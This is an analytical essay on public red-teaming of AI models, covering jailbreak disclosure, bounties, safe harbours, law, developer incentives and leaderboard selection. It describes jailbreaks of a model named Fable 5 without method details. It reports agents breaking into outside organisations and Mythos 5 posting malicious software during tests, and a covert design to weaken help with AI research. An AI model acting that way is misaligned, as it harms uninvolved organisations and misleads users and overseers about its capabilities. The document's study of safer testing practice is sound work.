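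Cyber safeguards are somewhere between these cases and vary more. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a popular program, the program's makers can patch it, which gives them a second chance to stop an attack. The patch helps only if the people running the program install it before someone exploits the flaw. Biological threats often have no equivalent of a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine.

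### Repairs that only partly work

An AI developer usually can't remove a weakness by changing a line of code. It can adjust a filter or train the model to refuse a certain kind of request, but the change may not stop variations nobody has tried. KataGo's creator trained the Go program to beat an attack, but a retrained version of the attacking program soon won again.

Anthropic faced a commercial version of this problem in June 2026. On the 9th it released Claude Fable 5. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from both models. Anthropic had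 no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company says that several less capable models it tested could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers would have gained almost nothing from Amazon's method. Anthropic is defending its own product, but it also reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

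Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The value of *s* in the formula may be lower, because that figure covers only one technique, and an attacker who reads about a blocked technique will try to alter it. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. A software patch seldom makes the rest of the program worse, but an AI developer can often block more attacks only by refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

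The suspension also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Software companies have a common scoring system for flaws, so a government that hears of a new flaw can quickly learn whether experts consider it trivial or critical. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it.

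The scale uses much the same reasoning as the condition for publication. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, even if it is embarrassing, so Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's finding a very low score. A technique that a trusted person has kept confidential scores lower than one that is already online, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Assessors can also raise the score if the repair will be slow. They cannot lower it below the calculated level, which is a sensible precaution because the assessor may be the company that has to admit to the problem.

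### One weakness, many companies

A private report works best when one company is responsible for the product. But an attack found on one company's language model often works on other companies' models, as it did in the contests on Gray Swan Arena. If the finder tells only the first company and publishes after 90 days, its competitors may learn of the attack when attackers do. If she tells all the companies, many more people know the secret, and the public has to wait for the slowest company.

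In his 2025 talk on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre proposed that anyone who finds a flaw should fill in a standard form with enough detail for others to reproduce it and judge its urgency. The report would then go to everybody who could help, which for a universal jailbreak might mean Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A report of a flaw planted in training data would also go to the data's suppliers and to companies such as Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other firms' models.

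Many software products share the same code libraries, so their makers have to coordinate repairs, which shows that AI developers could do the same. But AI companies are competitors, and a detailed report about one company's model is commercially useful to the others. A neutral organisation could receive the reports and give each developer only what it needs to repair its own model.

A company can change a model on its own servers for all users at once, which is even easier than sending out a software patch, but if it has published the weights, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The chance that a repair reaches all of those copies is close to zero, so the formula seems to imply that finders should almost never publish weaknesses in open models.

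Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may give attackers little that they don't already have, because someone with the weights can often retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publication also warns businesses that have built a product on the model. The greater risk is that the same attack will work on a better-guarded closed model, which outsiders can't retrain. Before publishing an attack on an open model, a researcher should therefore check whether it works on closed ones, and tell the developers of any that are vulnerable.

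### A promise not to punish researchers

None of this helps if the person who finds a weakness is afraid to report it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many researchers were afraid. The big developers' terms of service forbade jailbreaking, and a company could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions for public-interest work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied copyrighted work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

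They also report that some people studied less dangerous weaknesses because studying the dangerous ones might get them into trouble, and that some shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. They acknowledge that it also leaves out everyone who was too worried to start.

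They propose two safe harbours. The legal one would commit a company not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The technical one would commit it to make every reasonable effort not to suspend those testers' accounts, and to restore any account it closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report weaknesses promptly, and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period.

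One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, but the legal protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Somebody who sold a jailbreak or used one to steal money would not qualify. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, since a company loses very little by promising not to sue honest people.

It is less convincing for account suspensions, which have to happen quickly. A company that sees someone repeatedly asking about nerve agents can't wait to learn whether he follows the disclosure rules. Longpre and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse by the people they approve. That would probably work, but it would make public probing more like a large invited programme. Their alternative, an independent appeal after a suspension, keeps testing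 open to strangers but leaves those who are suspended locked out for a while.

They also insist that the company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves, so either could withdraw its promise to a researcher as soon as it disliked a finding.

### What developers offer, and what they keep secret

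OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the researchers found its scope unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for many companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. It extends HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour for software, under which disputes about good faith are supposed to be settled by common security research practices instead of the company's opinion. The template saves lawyers' time, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

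Bounties have spread faster than general protections. A bounty gives people who follow its rules permission to test, but usually only for a short list of weaknesses.

| Programme in 2026 | Weaknesses it pays for | Who can take part | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological safety, $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
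| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Mainly hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company secrets, and ways around account controls | Anyone who applies through the public programme | Rules of its security bounty, with additions |

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a fixed-term campaign, but in July OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme. OpenAI (2026) may also pay for a flaw outside the categories listed for its public bounty if the flaw leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It therefore prefers weaknesses that resemble ordinary software flaws and that it knows how to repair. SecurityWeek notes that the public bounty otherwise follows the same rules as the company's existing one for security flaws. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne in July for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

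Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw in ordinary software can normally publish once it is resolved. The private programmes depart from this practice. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the filters they tested.

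This rule has a reasonable defence. If a repair stops one version of an attack but not similar attacks, publishing the old version gives attackers a good place to start, as happened with KataGo. Keeping the method secret indefinitely seems right for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, because the possible harm is enormous and the repair is uncertain.

The defence doesn't extend to everything the agreements cover. Outsiders could safely learn how many universal jailbreaks a programme had found, how serious they were and how long each repair took. Anthropic has published some such figures, but its terms let the company decide when. A participant who thinks the company has left a dangerous weakness open for six months can't tell the public without breaking the agreement. A better contract would let participants publish a short notice, without the method, if the company had not repaired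 the weakness by a deadline.

### The law in late 2026

Researchers worry most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what the company authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues thought these risks were real for AI research. They mentioned that when the *New York Times* tested OpenAI's models for a copyright lawsuit, OpenAI portrayed the testing as hacking.

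The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years, and in 2023 it received a petition to exempt research on bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Office's advice and refused the exemption. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' terms and control of accounts, and that an exemption would not remove them.

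This was less of a defeat than it seems, because it suggests that ordinary prompting may often fall outside section 1201. But it left researchers dependent on the companies' own promises, which were the starting point of the safe-harbour proposal.

Criminal law is a little more reassuring. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's report on HackerOne's safe harbour. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It was also written with security flaws in mind, so someone who tests whether a chatbot produces racist abuse can't be sure it applies. A company's promise also can't make it legal to generate images that are criminal in themselves, even for a test.

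The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more explicit protection to a smaller group. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing within stated rules. A company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, compared with the usual 90 days in software, or longer if publishing the findings would make a serious risk worse. But signing is voluntary, and the company decides which applicants meet its criteria.

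Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, which may usefully reveal that a company has ignored reports of weaknesses, but they give only the auditor permission to test. In both Europe and America, then, the law in late 2026 helps evaluators whom companies have accepted more than it helps a member of the public who finds something alarming on a free account.

### When a closed test harms outsiders

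A weakness kept secret can still affect others outside the company. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Ten days later Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The first of these tests took place in April. Mythos 5 had posted malicious software to a public code library, and the software ran on 15 systems.

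These organisations had not agreed to take part in a test. Longpre and colleagues' rules for outside researchers would have required the testers to stay away from other people's systems, and developers could reasonably hold their own staff to the same standard. The delays also mattered, because an organisation that doesn't know who broke in, or how, will have trouble finding out what the intruder changed. It therefore has a much stronger claim to a prompt and detailed report than the general public does.

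The incidents weaken the assumption that a closed test puts only the developer at risk. They are not an argument for giving strangers the same models with the same freedom, which would probably have led to more break-ins. A company can often justify keeping an attack method confidential while it works on a repair, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the details from people whose computers its models have already entered.

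## What openness costs and earns a developer

A developer may believe public probing would make its system safer and still decide against it, because the developer bears most of the burden while customers, bystanders and even competitors share the benefits. Amazon's jailbreak report in June 2026, for example, led to Anthropic's Fable 5 being off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The costs

When a developer invites attacks, the public associates it with the failures they expose. A closed rival may have the same weaknesses, but customers never hear about them and may conclude that the open company's product is worse. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on OpenAI Five, told GamesBeat that many of the team, who had been concentrating on beating professionals, felt "anticipation and fear" about the program's public weekend. Contests that give models false names reduce the damage to a developer's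 reputation, at least until the organisers publish results by company.

Rivals can also imitate a system by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and said that distillation greatly shortened development and cut its cost. American officials think it costs US developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an anonymous source in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Computer Weekly's *US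 artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse the US companies making this complaint of training on other people's data without permission.

These campaigns used products that were already on sale. Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 produced a little over 300,000 chats, equal to about 2% of the campaigns' 16 million exchanges, although one chat can contain several exchanges. A company that already sells its model therefore gives away little more by letting people attack it for a week. The worry is more serious for unreleased models and for deep access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer, first observed in July 2026. METR received the same kind of material for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The material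 most useful to a good tester may also be the most useful to an imitator, which is a fair reason to give deep access only to people the developer trusts.

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. GamesBeat reports that as many as 1,583 people played OpenAI Five at once, but the public games totaled only 10.7 years of play, compared with 45,000 years in training. Staff time may matter more with language models, because somebody has to read each report, reproduce the failure and decide how bad it is.

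Public reports also create a record of what the company knew. A company that ignored a known danger is usually in a weaker legal position than one that had no reason to suspect it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers limits most damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A record of unanswered jailbreak reports could help a customer argue that the exception applies. The contract can't limit claims by bystanders who never signed it.

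### The gains

A public challenge can be a very cheap way to test a system, since the developer may pay only those who succeed. It can also be more convincing than the developer's own report. A developer that expects its system to fail quickly has good reason not to invite the public, so the invitation is some evidence of strength, provided the rules make failure possible.

Openness also brings publicity. GamesBeat reports that 486,000 people watched OpenAI Five's public games on the streaming site Twitch for an average of seven minutes each, or nearly 57,000 hours in total. However, a humiliating defeat would have reached the same audience.

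A challenge also identifies skilled people whom the developer might want to hire, though how often contests lead to jobs is unclear.

### Two developers with the same choice

Suppose developers A and B sell similar models. Opening a model to public probing costs its developer $3 million in staff time and bad publicity. The resulting repairs are worth $2 million to that developer and another $2 million to its rival, which can learn from the published results because many attacks work on both models. If only one developer opens its model, customers worth $1 million also move to the other, whose failures they haven't seen. Each cell in the table gives A's gain and then B's, in millions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

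| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays closed | 0, 0 | +3, −2 |
| A opens | −2, +3 | +1, +1 |

If B stays closed, A loses $2 million by opening. If B opens, A gains $1 million by opening too, but $3 million by staying closed. A therefore does better by staying closed whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both stay closed and gain nothing, although each would gain $1 million if both opened.

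An enforced law or industry agreement requiring both developers to open their systems to public probing would solve the problem. So would a fine of more than $2 million for staying closed, because a developer gains $2 million by staying closed, whatever the other does.

Customers could have the same effect if they came to treat silence as a bad sign. If more than $1 million of business moved to the only developer to open, instead of away from it, opening would become the better choice for both developers. Customers would need to be able to tell a serious challenge from an advertisement.

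Liability for concealed flaws would have to cost a closed developer more than $2 million on average. A 10% chance of paying $30 million, for instance, would be enough. But a law that punished only the concealment of known flaws would reward companies for not looking for them. It would work better if it also covered flaws that reasonable testing would have found, and if it were more lenient with companies that promptly reported and repaired weaknesses.

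The dilemma depends on the numbers in the table. If opening cost $5 million, each developer would lose $1 million when both opened, and neither would have a reason to want a shared rule. Developers also face the choice again with every new model, so each can reward the other's openness or retaliate against its secrecy. They can also cooperate when it suits them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about imitation campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

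Real developers also differ from one another. One with an unusually robust system may gain enough from proving it to open that system even if no competitor does, and customers may then wonder why the others haven't. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run challenges that no law required, so openness evidently benefits developers sometimes, at least when they design the test. The model's most serious limitation is that its payoffs count only the developers' money, so an outcome that suits both companies could still be terrible for the public.

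### Public testing as a way to climb a ranking

Public testing can help a developer compete without revealing much about its system's weaknesses. On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

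Each score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and on what. A developer that measures several versions and publishes the highest score will therefore, on average, publish a higher score than if it had measured only one, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

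Arena, which operates the site, replied that these scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its highest score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% ranges, publishing the better score of two identical copies would add about six points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 20. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. The two estimates are compatible because more votes reduce the noise.

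*The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives much larger figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these come from a simulation whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The objection is sound, and the two figures conflict, which is another reason not to rely on either.

A developer can also enter versions that really differ. In a second experiment, two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena sees nothing wrong with choosing the better one, since a good ranking should help developers find their best model. But the best model for these voters may not be the best for other purposes. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from the site, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%,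 but it improved little on other tasks. Arena answers that this test can't show how the model would do on the site itself, because it uses 500 fixed questions and an automated judge.

The data is valuable, and large companies get most of it. By the study's estimate, Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with published weights shared 29.7%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have an interest in the outcome. Arena denies favouring anyone and says that every provider may test privately. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI.

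The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena promised less, saying that when more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

Visitors to the site mostly vote for the answer they like, so a developer can rise in the ranking without learning of any dangerous failures. The same selection could distort a safety contest if a developer entered ten disguised versions and advertised the result of whichever one happened to withstand the attacks. Organisers can prevent this by recording beforehand which version the developer intends to sell and publishing the results for every version.

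### Who sets the rules of a challenge

Developers usually decide how long their own challenges last. If Anthropic's week-long demonstration had ended after five days, the company could have truthfully said that nobody had cleared every level. OpenAI Five's challenge lasted four days, which was too short to show whether others would have copied the one opponent that beat it reliably.

The developer also chooses which weaknesses the public is asked to look for. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for weaknesses in two models whose weights it had published. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, lists deception, data leaks, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) among those the company wanted. The challenge did not emphasise more familiar harms, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to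 chatbots. OpenAI wanted only previously unreported weaknesses, but Weedon found it unclear which ones the company already knew about, or whether it had dealt with them.

Paying for new discoveries makes sense because a developer learns little from repeated reports of an old trick. But a contest that excludes known problems can't show whether the developer has fixed them. Because the weights were already public, any discoveries would mainly help with later models.

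How a developer defines a successful attack matters just as much. Anthropic reported that its first bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, but it also published the partial successes, so readers could judge that result for themselves. Greg Brockman correctly said that nobody had found an easy exploit in OpenAI Five, but one team had found a difficult one.

Weedon wants developers to report which findings they acted on, how they set priorities, and whether anything changed. Developers could also publish the challenge's length, criteria and reporting date before it starts. If a company then kept quiet about an embarrassing result, its silence would at least be obvious.

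### What outside testers earn

Both the payments and the hours are known for Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration. The bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. Because the hours are uncertain, the true rate could be from $13 to $29. The demonstration paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour, but all of the money went to four people and the other 335 participants earned nothing.

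Prizes averaged only about $86 per contestant in both the spring and late-2025 contests on Gray Swan Arena, or 10 to 15 cents per attempt.

Rewards for success are much higher. Bounty testers who found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's later systems reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. At Anthropic's 2026 maximum reward of $35,000, that would work out to about $1,300 an hour. But the 27-hour average comes from an earlier programme and excludes testers who failed. Calculating an hourly rate for OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward would require knowing how long its participants work.

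Critics object that wealthy companies get skilled work for less than they would pay contractors. Ordinary users also contribute for free. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company use people's feedback however it likes without paying them.

The best answer is that nobody has to take part. Many people enjoy breaking things, and a contest gives someone without credentials a chance to win money and a reputation. This is fairly convincing for a public contest whose winners can talk about what they did, but less so for a private bounty, where a non-disclosure agreement may prevent a tester from ever describing her best work.

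Paying for careful but unsuccessful work would answer most of the objection. At $50 an hour, for example, Anthropic's demonstration would have cost $185,000 instead of $55,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. The company would need to check that people had worked the hours they claimed, perhaps by paying only for documented attempts.

### Testing by rivals

Competitors have the skill and the motive to find weaknesses, but the big developers' terms restrict how they can use the systems. Anthropic's commercial terms, which the tracking site ConductAtlas quoted in 2026, forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval. OpenAI's consumer terms, in a July 2026 copy, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban.

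None of these clauses forbids a rival from comparing models, but OpenAI's terms also forbid bypassing "safety mitigations", and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid bypassing its "protective measures". A rival can therefore probably measure how well a model writes code, but needs permission or a safe harbour to test its safeguards. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms", which a cautious tester could read as covering an accurate but embarrassing report.

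Some terms restrict publication too. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use many unfinished products only for testing, and forbid them from showing the output to third parties without permission. Google exempts certain models on one of its platforms, but where the rule applies, a tester who found a failure could not publish the output that proved it without permission.

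It is hard to separate testing a rival's model from copying it. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on tasks ranging from programming to questions about self-harm. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI told Wired that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests. That was reasonable, but it left Anthropic to decide which of a competitor's tests counted as safety tests.

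Restrictions built into a model can be worse for testers than restrictions in a contract. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give deliberately weakened help with advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised within about a day and promised to make the limits visible. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would still have had the full model for its own research. Under the original policy, an outsider testing Fable 5's ability to speed up AI research could have unknowingly measured the weakened version and reported that the model was less capable than it was.
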